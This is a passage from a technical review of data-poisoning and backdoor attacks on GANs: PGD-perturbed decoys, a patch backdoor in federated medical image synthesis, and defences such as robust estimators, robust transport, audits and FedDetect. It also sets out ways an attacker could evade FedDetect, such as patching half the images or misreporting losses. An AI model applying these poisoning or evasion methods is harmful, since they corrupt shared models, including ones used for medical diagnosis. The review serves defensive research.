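PGD needs a discriminator to attack, but the victim's does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the data. Rudavskyy and Miri substituted the finished discriminator from the GAN they had trained to make the decoys. They relied on transferability, which means that adversarial examples computed for one network often fool another trained for the same task. Their attacker knew the victim's architecture and training settings but not its weights, and they suggest that an attacker could succeed without knowing the architecture either.

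For three of the four GANs, they passed the substitute's score through a sigmoid and gave PGD a target of 1 for early-epoch decoys and 0 for downgrades. Since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, this amounts to pushing the raw score up or down. The fourth GAN, AC-GAN, has a discriminator that also predicts an image's class, using layers shared with the real/fake score, so the PGD loss included both outputs.

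A rough substitute may be good enough here because the decoys are labeled as real in training, so the victim's discriminator learns to accept them whether or not the perturbation transfers. It is also unclear which direction of perturbation should do more harm. A discriminator that already accepts an early-epoch decoy learns little from it. A downgrade decoy carries patterns that the discriminator associates with fakes, and the "real" label trains it to accept those patterns, possibly in the generator's output as well.

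### Thirteen successes in 32 settings

Rudavskyy and Miri tested four victim models. CGAN is the basic conditional GAN, and AC-GAN adds the class prediction. WGAN is the Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights, and WGAN-GP replaces the clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient. They trained each model on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, with decoys of one kind or the other making up 10% or 20% of the data, and ran each of the 32 settings 50 times.

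They compared the FIDs with those of two controls, the same GAN trained on clean data and the same GAN trained on "bogus" data, which contained early-epoch images without the PGD step. An attack counted as successful only if the middle half of its 50 scores did not overlap with the middle half of either control's. They chose this strict rule because differences that passed the usual significance test were often too small to see in the generated images.

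| GAN | Successes on MNIST | Successes on Fashion-MNIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| AC-GAN | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| WGAN | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| WGAN-GP | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 8 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 13 of 32 |

Only WGAN-GP was vulnerable in every setting. AC-GAN's one failure on Fashion-MNIST came from early-epoch decoys, and WGAN's only failure came from downgrades at 20%. Among the successful attacks, early-epoch decoys usually did more damage than downgrades, by about 5% of FID on average. The exceptions were AC-GAN with 10% decoys and WGAN with 20%, both on MNIST.

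Rudavskyy and Miri concluded that such attacks are hard to carry out in practice, probably because GANs tolerate some noise in their data. They did not train any downstream models on the poisoned generators' output, so the effect on models such as classifiers is unknown.

The perturbations were large. Rudavskyy and Miri scaled pixels to lie between −1 and 1 and set PGD's limit to 1.0. They define PGD with a cap on each pixel, so every pixel could move by half its full range, enough to turn any image a uniform grey. If the limit had applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the pixels of a 28-by-28 image could have moved by only about 0.04 on average, which is hard to see. They describe regular, visible noise on the downgrade decoys, which fits the cap on each pixel.

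The size of the noise makes the comparison with the bogus control harder to interpret. A noisy decoy lies further from the real data than the same image without noise, so a generator that copies it will have a worse FID even if the noise has no special effect on the discriminator. A third control, with random noise of the same size, would have distinguished such an effect from the effect of distance alone. The comparison is even less direct for downgrades, because they start from genuine images and the control images do not.

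The smallest injection Rudavskyy and Miri tested was 10% decoys, which would be 6,000 decoys in a dataset of 60,000 images. Their abstract gives 10% as the lower bound on the injection size for early-epoch decoys, but they did not test whether a smaller injection would work. For downgrades, the abstract puts the lower bound between 10% and 20%.

### Filtering with a clean GAN

Rudavskyy and Miri then tried to remove the decoys before training. They used Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues introduced in 2018 to protect classifiers. The defender trains a GAN on clean data and, for each incoming image, searches for the generator input that produces the closest match. If the best match is poor, the image probably did not come from the clean distribution, and the defender discards it.

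Any such filter also discards some genuine images. Rudavskyy and Miri treated the loss of 20–30% of them as acceptable. Even with that loss, the attack succeeded only against WGAN-GP on Fashion-MNIST. Early-epoch decoys worked there at both injection sizes, 10% and 20%, while downgrades worked only at 20%. At 20%, the median FID was 130 for early-epoch decoys and 124 for downgrades, compared with 119 for the bogus control. At 10%, the FID for early-epoch decoys was 3.5% higher than the control's.

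These FIDs are projections, because retraining every GAN on filtered data would have taken too much computation. Rudavskyy and Miri assumed that FID rises linearly with the number of decoys, as it roughly had in their unfiltered runs, and estimated it from the number of decoys that remained after filtering. A simple model suggests that this overstates the remaining damage. Suppose the generator copies the poisoned data exactly, and the decoys differ from real images by ten standard deviations in one feature. In units of that feature's variance, the FID is then 5.7 with 10% decoys and 2.2 with 5%, while a straight line from zero to 5.7 would give 2.8 at 5%. If the decoys are only one standard deviation away, the linear estimate is about twice the true value.

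Other omissions favour the defender. A filter that catches half the decoys in a 20% injection and discards a quarter of the genuine images leaves decoys at 14% of the remaining data, because the total shrinks too. The projected scores also don't account for the harm from training on a smaller dataset.

The filter was better than a real defender could expect. To save computation, Rudavskyy and Miri built it from the GAN that had made the decoys, and that GAN had trained on the entire clean dataset. They acknowledge that this probably makes detection look too easy. A defender with that much clean data would have little reason to train on any other data.

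*Security of Generative Adversarial Networks*, the master's thesis behind the paper, also claims that current countermeasures likely cannot defend GANs trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single example, but that limit loosens in proportion to the number of examples an attacker controls, so it guarantees very little against thousands of decoys.

### Does a complex loss explain the pattern?

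Rudavskyy and Miri attribute the differences in vulnerability between GANs to the complexity of their loss functions. WGAN and WGAN-GP use a more sophisticated measure of distance than the other two, and within each pair the GAN with the more complex loss was more vulnerable.

They do not define complexity, and the ranking does not follow it closely. AC-GAN failed four times and WGAN once, so the Wasserstein pair's overall lead comes entirely from WGAN-GP. They also link the advantage of early-epoch decoys to the dataset's sophistication. Early-epoch decoys held up better than downgrades on Fashion-MNIST, but the attack as a whole succeeded less often there than on the simpler MNIST.

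The Wasserstein distance is more sensitive to distant samples than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which could make Wasserstein GANs easier to poison. That cannot be the whole explanation, because WGAN uses the same distance as WGAN-GP and mostly withstood the attack. The two differ in their critics. Weight clipping restricts WGAN's critic to fairly simple functions, and if these cannot represent the decoys' pattern, the generator cannot learn it from the critic. WGAN-GP's critic is more capable, so its generator may learn all of the training data better, including the decoys.

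Two features of the experiment could also have produced part of the pattern. The success rule depends on how much FID varies between runs, so a GAN that trains consistently will fail the test after less damage than an erratic one. To save computation, Rudavskyy and Miri also made the decoys for CGAN and AC-GAN from a single class, which they could not do for the Wasserstein GANs because those take no class label. A conditional generator may have confined the damage to that class.

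Counting the generated images that resembled decoys would help decide between these explanations. FID cannot distinguish them because it rises both when a generator copies the decoys and when its ordinary digits get worse.

### What robust statistics can guarantee

Statisticians have studied poisoned data since the 1960s, when Peter Huber proposed what is now the standard model of it. A share $\varepsilon$ of the samples comes from an arbitrary distribution $q$, and the rest comes from the distribution $p$ that the statistician wants to learn:

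$$r=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,q$$

In Rudavskyy and Miri's experiments, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or 0.2 and $q$ is the distribution of the decoys.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls this model quite pessimistic because, while $\varepsilon$ stays constant, no method can recover the truth exactly, even with unlimited data. This is because different clean distributions can produce the same mixture. For example, data that are 45% A, 45% B and 10% C could be an even split of A and B to which an attacker added 10% C, or genuine data with 50% A, 39% B and 11% C to which the attacker added 10% B. Even a defender who knows the attacker's share exactly cannot tell whether C belongs in the data.

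A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about $p$. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, assume that the clean data form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions with a known shape, so that only its centre is unknown. The plain average is a poor estimate of that centre, because a few sufficiently distant outliers can move it anywhere. The best possible squared error in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

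$$\max\left(\frac{d}{n},\ \varepsilon^2\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. More data shrink the first term, but the second stays. An older method, Tukey's median, achieves this rate. It picks the point for which every flat cut through it leaves as many samples as possible on the emptier side. The known algorithms for it, however, take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

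Gao and colleagues showed that Tukey's median is equivalent to a kind of GAN whose discriminator can only divide space with flat cuts. They then replaced the cuts with neural networks, which gradient descent can train, and asked which networks keep the guarantee.

A GAN that uses the original loss does not resist outliers if its discriminator has no hidden layer. Gao and colleagues proved that such a discriminator can only compare the averages of its inputs, so the generator does best by matching the contaminated average. In one dimension, with 80% of the data centred at 1 and 20% at $t$, the generator's estimate of the centre settles near $0.8+0.2t$ and follows the outliers indefinitely. (The paper swaps the two coefficients.) With one hidden layer, the estimate stays near 1 for every $t$. The layer's activations are bounded, which limits how much an outlier can contribute, however distant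 it is.

Their main theorem for the original GAN loss covers discriminators with one hidden layer, bounded activations and a limit on the total size of the output weights. The generator that solves this game achieves the optimal rate for every possible $q$. With a deep discriminator that uses the more common ReLU activations, which are unbounded, the rate is within a logarithmic factor of optimal if the weights in each layer are limited. The one-hidden-layer result also extends to the elliptical distributions, a broader family that includes some distributions with no mean.

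The optimal rate also holds for a GAN that minimises the total variation distance and whose discriminator has no hidden layer, but training often fails to reach it. When the outliers lie far to one side, the discriminator learns to classify points on that side as real, which pushes the generator towards the outliers. Correcting this would require the discriminator's weights to change sign, but the gradient moves them in the opposite direction.

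The table gives some of the errors Gao and colleagues measured in 100 dimensions, with 50,000 samples, 20% outliers and ten repeats. The second column, which they do not report, is the error the outliers would cause in a plain average.

| Shift of the outliers in each dimension | Plain average (calculated) | Total variation GAN, no hidden layer | Original GAN loss, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
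| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.57 | 0.06 |

The total variation GAN does no better than averaging when outliers are far from the real data, while the GAN with the original loss and a hidden layer is barely affected by them. But when the outliers are close to the real data, neither GAN improves much on the average. An attacker facing a robust GAN would therefore do better to plant samples that differ only moderately from genuine ones.

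The guarantee does not apply to image GANs. Gao and colleagues' generator can only shift a Gaussian, so it could not reproduce a separate cluster of outliers even if the discriminator rewarded it. An image generator can learn almost any distribution, and its best solution is to reproduce the decoys along with the rest of the training data. The theorems also describe the game's solution but do not prove that training finds it. In the experiments, the generator started from the median of each coordinate, which already resists outliers, whereas an image generator starts from random weights.

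Even in simple families of distributions, the right discriminator depends on the quantity being estimated. *Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation* (2019) found that discriminators that suffice for robustly estimating the centre of the data may be too weak for estimating the covariance matrix, which describes the shape of the data cloud, and proposed modified ones. There is no comparable result on which discriminator would suffice for the distribution of photographs.

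### Giving suspicious samples less weight

Another approach lets the GAN ignore part of its data. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi, 2020) addresses a weakness of the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to move one distribution onto another. Because every sample must be moved in full, a few distant outliers can account for much of the total. In the paper's illustration, 5% outliers changed the distance greatly.

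Their remedy adds a third network, $W$, that gives each real sample a weight. The GAN then solves

$$\min_{W,G}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}[W(x)D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

where $D$ is a Wasserstein critic. The weights cannot be negative, must average 1, and must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[(W-1)^2]\le 2\rho$. The constant $\rho$ is a budget for ignoring data. Since $W$ minimises the objective, it moves weight away from the samples that the critic scores highest, which are the ones that the generator is furthest from producing.

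The budget needed to remove a share $\varepsilon$ completely follows from the constraint. Those samples get weight 0 and the rest get $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(W-1)^2]=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and $\rho=\varepsilon/\big(2(1-\varepsilon)\big)$, the value that Balaji and colleagues recommend when the share is known. For 10% decoys it is about 0.056. They also proved an upper bound on the robust distance, and with this budget the bound equals the distance that the clean data alone would give.

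Balaji and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits mixed in as outliers. An ordinary Wasserstein GAN generated both photographs and digits, while the robust one generated only photographs. As they raised $\rho$ from 0 to 0.1, FID fell from 37.5 to 29.9, and at 0.15 it was 30.2. On clean data, using the method with $\rho=0.3$ barely changed FID, which went from 28.5 to 29.5 for one architecture and from 21.7 to 21.6 for another.

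That last result is reassuring about average quality but less so about rare images. By the formula above, a budget of 0.3 would allow the GAN to ignore up to 37.5% of its data. The weights measure how hard a sample is to generate, and an unusual genuine image can be as hard to generate as a planted one. FID might not change noticeably if the GAN ignored a small group of these unusual images.

Other researchers have obtained similar results with different methods. *On Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) trained generators on MNIST contaminated with noise images. The robust objective produced clean digits, while the standard one produced digits mixed with noise. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) doesn't use the third network. Instead, it penalises the critic's highest score, which reduces the benefit of giving extreme scores to a few outliers. *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal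 Transport Maps* (2026) proposes a framework for conditional generation that is robust to outliers.

Robust transport may not stop early-epoch decoys. Balaji and colleagues define outliers as samples much further from the generator's distribution than the clean data are. Digits among colour photographs fit this definition well, but early-epoch decoys, apart from their PGD noise, are exactly what a barely trained generator produces. Early in training, $W$ would therefore probably not discount them much.

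Another problem is that the objective can reach its minimum, zero, whether the generator exactly copies the clean data or the poisoned data. This happens in the first case if $W$ removes all the decoys, and in the second if every weight equals 1. The defence therefore works only if $W$ learns to ignore the decoys before the generator learns to make them.

Another reason downgrade decoys fit the definition of outliers poorly is that each one lies within a limited distance of a genuine image. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies an attacker who changes a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples arbitrarily and the others by a small amount on average. It gives an efficient estimator designed to stay close to the clean distribution in Wasserstein distance. This setting describes altered images better than Huber's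 model does, but the estimator is not a GAN.

### Checking a random sample by hand

If the data cannot reveal which samples are genuine, the missing information has to come from outside. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, argue that robust losses limit the influence of contamination but do not settle which distribution to learn, so the error persists when contaminants overlap with the real data. Their method adds a small audit. An automatic classifier gives each of the $N$ samples a score $\tilde I_j$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be genuine, and people establish the true answer $I_j$ (0 or 1) for a random subset $L$ of $m$ samples. Any sum over the genuine samples can then be estimated as

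$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde I_j\,h(x_j)+\frac{N}{m}\sum_{j\in L}(I_j-\tilde I_j)\,h(x_j)$$

where $h$ is whatever quantity the training objective adds up. Suppose the classifier's scores imply 5,000 genuine images out of 10,000, and an audit of 1,000 shows that the scores overcounted by 100. Scaling up by ten, the method subtracts 1,000 and arrives at 4,000. The estimate is correct on average however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier makes it noisier.

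Gligić and Farahi apply this correction to the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples by their average similarity under a fixed formula and so needs no discriminator. To compare generators, they used a pool of 10,000 images, 60% of them Japanese characters or characters from the Omniglot collection of alphabets instead of MNIST digits. Measured by the same discrepancy on test images, the corrected objective with 1,000 audited images brought three kinds of generator much closer to clean MNIST than the uncorrected alternatives did, including adversarial training of the same generator. On FID, which neither method optimises directly, the corrected objective did clearly better than adversarial training when the pool contained Omniglot characters, but adversarial training was competitive when it contained Japanese ones.

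In principle, the same correction could be applied to a discriminator's loss, since the real-data term of the GAN value function is also a sum over samples. But because that term uses a logarithm and an audited fake receives a negative weight (up to nine times its score with a 10% audit), the discriminator could increase its objective without limit by pushing its output for that image towards zero. A bounded loss would avoid this, but Gligić and Farahi did not try the correction in a GAN.

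They also list adversarial contamination among the cases they have not tested. The correction assumes that auditors make no mistakes, and an attacker would design decoys to pass inspection. Rudavskyy and Miri consider early-epoch decoys likely to escape a human observer, because the images are often unreadable and their noise has no obvious pattern that would suggest intent. They did not test this with human inspectors. However, an auditor can reject an unreadable digit without suspecting an attack, because it does not belong in the dataset. Downgrade decoys could be harder to reject because the original digit or garment is still recognisable, at least if the attacker uses less noise than Rudavskyy and Miri did.

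## Marked images from one hospital in a shared medical image generator

Hospitals that train a generator through federated learning don't share their scans, so they can't audit samples of each other's training data by hand. One hospital can therefore give its discriminator altered images that the others never see. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, simulated four hospitals and pasted the same small patch onto every image at one of them. The patch covered 0.39% of each image but ruined the generator that all four were training. Their longer study, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2022), extended the attack to conditional GANs and chest X-rays, and tested how the damaged images affect a diagnostic classifier.

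### What the attacker controls

Each hospital has its own generator and discriminator. In every round, the hospital receives the server's current generator, trains both networks for one pass over its own images and returns the generator's parameters, which the server combines by FedAvg. Each discriminator stays at its hospital because it processes patients' images directly, and shared gradients can leak such data. The server therefore never receives the network that the attacker corrupts.

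Jin and Li assume that a malicious hospital can change only its own images. Every hospital runs the prescribed training software on trusted hardware and returns the parameters that the software computes, so a malicious hospital can't multiply its update to outweigh the others. They also assume that fewer than half of the hospitals are malicious.

The same damage could happen without an attacker. In the first paper, Jin and Li point out that triggers in medical images could come from sensor or image-preparation artifacts, intended or not. A scanner that prints the same logo in the corner of every X-ray would have much the same effect as the malicious hospital they describe.

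### How the patch spoils the feedback

At the malicious hospital, every real image carries the patch and no generated image does. The local discriminator can separate the two perfectly using only the bottom right corner, so training does not force it to learn about skin or lungs. In the first paper, its loss dropped to nearly zero at the very start of training, while the losses of the other three discriminators fluctuated as usual.

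This feedback is accurate, unlike the flipped scores in Xu and colleagues' attack, because the generated images are fake and the discriminator scores them as fake. But a convincing lesion and a smear of noise both lack the patch, so both score close to zero, and the generator gets no information about which is better. In what Jin and Li describe as contamination, the hospital's local generator deteriorates, the server averages it with the other three, and all four hospitals start the next round from the damaged result.

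Their account does not fully explain why training fails. They write the generator's loss as $\log(1-D)$, which is flat when $D$ is close to zero. A hospital in that flat region would have almost no gradient, so it would return almost the same generator it received. The average would then keep three quarters of the other hospitals' progress, so training would slow down but not fail.

The optimiser may explain the difference. Jin and Li used Adam, which divides the gradient for each weight by its recent typical size, so even tiny gradients produce steps of nearly the usual length. One pass over 824 images in batches of 32 takes about 26 steps, during which the malicious hospital's generator could drift far in a direction unrelated to image quality. Another possibility is that the code used the alternative loss, $-\log D$, as many GAN implementations do, in which case the gradients would have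 been large from the start. Both explanations are inferences, and plotting how far each hospital's generator moved per round would test them.

### Why the generator does not simply learn the patch

The malicious discriminator's feedback consistently pushes the generator to add the patch. A GAN trained at that hospital alone should eventually learn to draw it, just as the generator in the earlier example learned to produce outcome C. In the shared GAN, however, the other three discriminators train on real images without the patch. If the generator starts to draw it, they can score those images as fake, and their hospitals' updates push the generator to stop.

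The claim that the other three clients train the patch away is an inference that Jin and Li did not test directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed a closely parallel effect in federated classifiers. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, they reported that later updates from benign participants dilute a backdoor until it fails. They designed a more persistent backdoor by combining several versions of the trigger. On a dataset of traffic signs, its success rate 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50% above the baseline's.

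A calculation suggests how far three honest hospitals could suppress the patch if training worked perfectly. Let $p$ be the distribution of clean images and $p_\delta$ the same distribution with the patch added. If every discriminator is optimal and averaging the generators amounts to averaging the hospitals' losses, the shared generator minimises

$$\tfrac34\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,g)+\tfrac14\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_\delta,g)$$

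The best generator mixes clean and patched images. Setting the derivative with respect to the patched share $a$ to zero gives

$$\left(\frac{2-a}{1-a}\right)^3=\frac{1+a}{a}$$

and $a\approx 0.115$. A single discriminator trained on all four hospitals' images would lead to a share of 25%. Separate discriminators therefore cut the patch's share by about half, and the remaining 88% of the output would be perfectly good images. Jin and Li's generator did far worse than this, so the damage must come from training that never gets near the optimum.

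One of Jin and Li's own experiments supports this reading. In the first paper, they switched every hospital to WGAN-GP, the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, whose critic still provides a useful gradient when it separates real from fake easily. The generator recovered, but the patch was now visible in some of its images, so the generator does pick up part of the patch when it gets usable feedback. In theory it shouldn't keep any, because the Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to the share of images that need changing. The three honest hospitals therefore outweigh the fourth completely, and the best $a$ is zero. Perhaps the malicious hospital put the patch back each round faster than the others removed it. The result fits Rudavskyy and Miri's experiments, in which WGAN-GP was the only model that decoys harmed in every setting.

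### Damage to skin and chest images

The longer study used 3,297 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant, and 5,856 chest X-rays of people with and without pneumonia. Jin and Li resized all the images to 256×256 pixels and divided each set at random into four equal shares. They combined the generator of StyleGAN2-ADA, a model known for high-quality images, with a simpler discriminator, and trained for 200 rounds. The patch was a square of random colours on the skin images and a white square on the X-rays, where colour would have looked out of place. It was 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide and covered 0.39%, 1.56% or 6.25% of the image.

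In the first paper, which used 1,000 skin images per hospital and no class labels, the smallest patch raised FID from 122 to 394. FID is unreliable on small datasets, so Jin and Li also reported the kernel inception distance, a related measure where lower is also better. It rose from 0.070 to 0.455. The generated images looked completely corrupted.

The longer study reports LPIPS instead. With the 32×32 patch, the score rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign lesions and from 0.74 to 1.03 for malignant ones. The chest X-rays show how the damage varied with the size of the patch:

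| Patch | Share of the image | LPIPS, healthy | LPIPS, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 16×16 | 0.39% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 32×32 | 1.56% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 64×64 | 6.25% | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The largest patch was not always the most damaging. Jin and Li judged by eye that the 32×32 patch did the most harm on skin images and the 64×64 patch on X-rays. But the worst LPIPS scores on X-rays came from the smallest patch for healthy lungs and the middle one for pneumonia. A larger patch can't help a discriminator that already separates real from fake perfectly with a small one, so the differences between patch sizes may just be variation between training runs.

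LPIPS is an awkward measure here because it compares two images, and a generated lesion has no original to match. Even two genuine photographs of different lesions would not score zero, so the unattacked generator's 0.67 means little by itself. LPIPS would also not penalise a generator that produced the same plausible lesion every time. The FID result is better evidence that the attack worked, because FID compares whole sets of images.

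### Training a diagnostic classifier on the output

Jin and Li also tested whether the synthetic images were useful for training a diagnostic model. They trained DenseNet121, a standard image classifier, on between 1 and 500 real images per class, to imitate a hospital with little data of its own. They added 1,000 synthetic images per class from an unattacked generator, one attacked with the 32×32 patch, or one attacked but protected by their defence, FedDetect. One test set contained 300 benign and 300 malignant lesions, and the other contained 234 X-rays of each class. They trained every classifier five times with different random seeds.

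Good synthetic images helped a lot when real ones were scarce. With one real skin image per class, the classifier's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, and adding synthetic images raised it to 73%. With 500 real images per class, adding images from the protected generator raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, or 42 more lesions classified correctly out of 600. On X-rays, synthetic images helped only when there were fewer than about 200 real images per class.

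On the X-rays, the curve for poisoned synthetic images lies below all the others, including the one for no synthetic images. On skin lesions, adding poisoned images made the classifier worse only when there were more than 200 real images per class. With fewer, the classifier learned so little from the real images alone that adding poisoned ones did not make it worse. At 200 real images per class, poisoned images still made up five sixths of the training set.

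Jin and Li show the accuracy with poisoned images only as a plotted curve, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is not. The five repeats concern the classifier, so they do not measure how much the generator varies between training runs.

In the X-ray experiment, the four hospitals' shares of 1,464 images add up to all 5,856 in the dataset, so the generators had already trained on the test images unless those came from elsewhere. This could overstate how useful the generators' output would be to a diagnostic model used on new patients. The comparison between attacked and unattacked generators is less affected because both had the same advantage.

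### How FedDetect works

A discriminator that rejects every fake leaves its generator with a high loss, and the server can ask for that loss without seeing any images. FedDetect uses this to find the malicious hospital and gradually exclude it:

1. For the first ten rounds, the server only averages the generators. After that, each hospital reports its generator's loss along with the parameters.
2. The server runs an isolation forest on the reported losses, which flags any that are unlike the rest.
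3. If it flags at least one hospital but fewer than half of them, the server adds 1 to each flagged hospital's count $c$ and multiplies that hospital's weight by $d^{\,c}$, where $d$ is a constant below 1.
4. The server rescales the weights to add up to 1 and computes the weighted average.

An isolation forest cuts the range of values at random points until every value stands alone. It repeats this many times and records how many cuts each value needed. An outlier needs few, because most random cuts fall in the gap between it and the others. If $\bar h$ is the average number of cuts, a value's score is

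$$2^{-\bar h/C(n)},\qquad C(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of values, $H(n-1)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$ and $C(n)$ is the number of cuts an average value would need. With four hospitals, $C(4)\approx 2.17$. Suppose three losses lie close together and the fourth is far away. The fourth needs one cut and scores about 0.73, while each of the others needs about 2.67 and scores about 0.43.

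The penalty grows quickly because the count never resets. After $k$ flags, FedDetect has multiplied the hospital's weight by $d^{\,k(k+1)/2}$. Jin and Li set $d=0.9$ for skin images. If no other hospital is flagged, the malicious hospital's share of the average falls from 25% to about 6% after five flags and to 0.1% after ten. With $d=0.8$, their setting for X-rays, its share falls to about 1% after five.

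Jin and Li say the ten-round warm-up gives the malicious discriminator time to overfit the patch, but in their first paper its loss was close to zero from the beginning. The warm-up may matter more for the honest hospitals. At first, every discriminator easily rejects the generator's poor images, so all four generators have similar losses. The malicious hospital stands out only once the honest discriminators become less certain.

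### Alternatives to FedDetect

Few defences against backdoors in classifiers can be adapted to a federated GAN, because most require inspecting the training data or starting from a finished classifier. Jin and Li compared FedDetect with two that can be adapted, fine-tuning and augmentation. Fine-tuning retrains the finished generator on 500 clean images per class for 200 epochs. Augmentation either flips images horizontally at random or rotates them by up to 90 degrees before training, because moving the trigger often weakens backdoors in classifiers.

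The table gives LPIPS averaged over both classes and, except where marked, all three patch sizes. The averages for the undefended generators come from Jin and Li's individual scores.

| Setting | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Attack, no defence | 1.04 (32×32 patch only) | 0.64 |
| FedDetect | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.85 | 0.65 |

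FedDetect nearly undid the attack on both datasets. On the X-rays, the other two defences did no better on average than no defence.

Augmentation probably fails because the patch is still there after a flip or rotation. Every real image at the malicious hospital contains it somewhere, no generated image does, and an image network can detect the same pattern in different places. Rotation may also teach the generator to produce tilted chests. Jin and Li noticed that augmentation sometimes restored the outline of a chest but left it distorted.

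Fine-tuning produced both the best result on the skin lesions and one of the worst. On malignant lesions, its LPIPS score was 0.57 after the 32×32 attack, better than the 0.74 of an unattacked generator, but 0.96 after the 64×64 attack. A repaired generator should not outperform an unattacked one by that much, so fine-tuning may have made the generator imitate its clean images too closely, or LPIPS may be noisy here. The defence also needs 1,000 clean images in one place, more than any hospital had in this experiment.

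The first paper describes a better method to combine with FedDetect, which is switching to WGAN-GP. Jin and Li found that, under attack, an early version of FedDetect lowered FID from 394 to 132, switching to WGAN-GP lowered it to 110, and using both lowered it to 103. The visible patches disappeared only with both. The unattacked generator's FID of 122 is not a fair benchmark for the last two results, because that generator used the original loss. Jin and Li also changed the optimiser and the normalisation layers when they switched, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

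### Ways around the defence

FedDetect depends on hospitals reporting the generator's loss honestly. Jin and Li assume that trusted hardware guarantees this. The assumption fits their threat model but excludes the easiest way to evade the defence, in which a hospital changes its software to report an ordinary loss and keeps its full weight.

Even an attacker who controls only the images could make the loss less conspicuous by patching only half of them. Near the ideal equilibrium, an honest hospital's generator has a loss of about $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$. A discriminator that rejects every fake raises it to nearly 0. With half the images patched, the best discriminator gives a realistic, unpatched fake a score of $0.5/(0.5+1)=\tfrac13$, and the loss is $\log\tfrac23=-0.41$. The server might still detect this, depending on how much the losses at honest hospitals fluctuate. The attack would also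 do less damage, because the generator would again get some useful feedback on unpatched fakes.

The experiment is also small, with four hospitals. FedDetect can act only when it flags fewer than half of them, which here means exactly one, and the threat model allows at most one malicious hospital. In a larger group, several malicious hospitals would report similar losses, and similar values take more cuts to isolate.

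FedDetect could also exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients. Jin and Li divided each dataset at random, so all four hospitals had similar images. Real hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, and one that treats rare conditions might have an unusual generator loss for that reason alone. Ten flags in the 190 rounds after the warm-up would reduce its share to 0.1% under the skin lesion setting, and the shared generator would then learn almost nothing from its patients.

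Defences for federated learning in general have the same two problems. *FedGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence for systems with many malicious participants, finds that current methods have clear limitations when a large share of participants are malicious or their data differ greatly.

### Less visible attacks

Jin and Li call their attack a backdoor, but according to the definition in the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a backdoored model still does well at its main task. In this attack, the patch matters only during training, and the trained generator produces bad images for everyone. In NIST's terms, this is an availability attack. A developer would probably notice the bad images and discard the generator before it reached a diagnostic model, although an automated pipeline might not check the images.

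Later research has tried to make poisoned data harder to detect. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) studies attackers who use a GAN to make plausible but harmful training data, and proposes a defence. *PCDM* (2026) argues that such data can still be detected because a GAN's outputs are too consistent. It uses a diffusion model instead, and reports fewer statistical anomalies and more damage to the shared model. Both papers concern federated learning in general, not federated GANs.

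Data without an obvious mark would probably evade FedDetect too, but Jin and Li's attack depends on the mark to be effective. The mark gives the discriminator a shortcut for rejecting every fake, and this shortcut also produces the unusual loss. Without it, an attacker has to teach the generator something false while its images still look good. Malicious participants can do this by changing class labels, as in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026).

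An attacker can also change the statistical relationship between two chosen features in a generator's output, as *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes. The attack requires access to only part of the training data and no control over training. For example, a generator of skin images could draw convincing benign and malignant lesions but make dark colour more strongly associated with malignancy than it is in real patients. A classifier trained on those images might then miss pale cancers.

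## Participants who return feedback from untrained discriminators

Participants in joint training can damage a generator without meaning to. Because a finished generator is valuable, someone with no data may join, return made-up feedback and receive the generator at the end. These participants, called free-riders, do the most damage in designs where the generator depends directly on the feedback from each participant's discriminator.

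### One generator and many discriminators

The multi-discriminator GAN, or MD-GAN, is a design of this kind, with the only generator on the server and a discriminator at each participant. As *MD-GAN* describes it, each iteration has four steps:

1. The server generates batches of images and sends two to each participant.
2. The participant trains its discriminator on the first batch and some of its real images.
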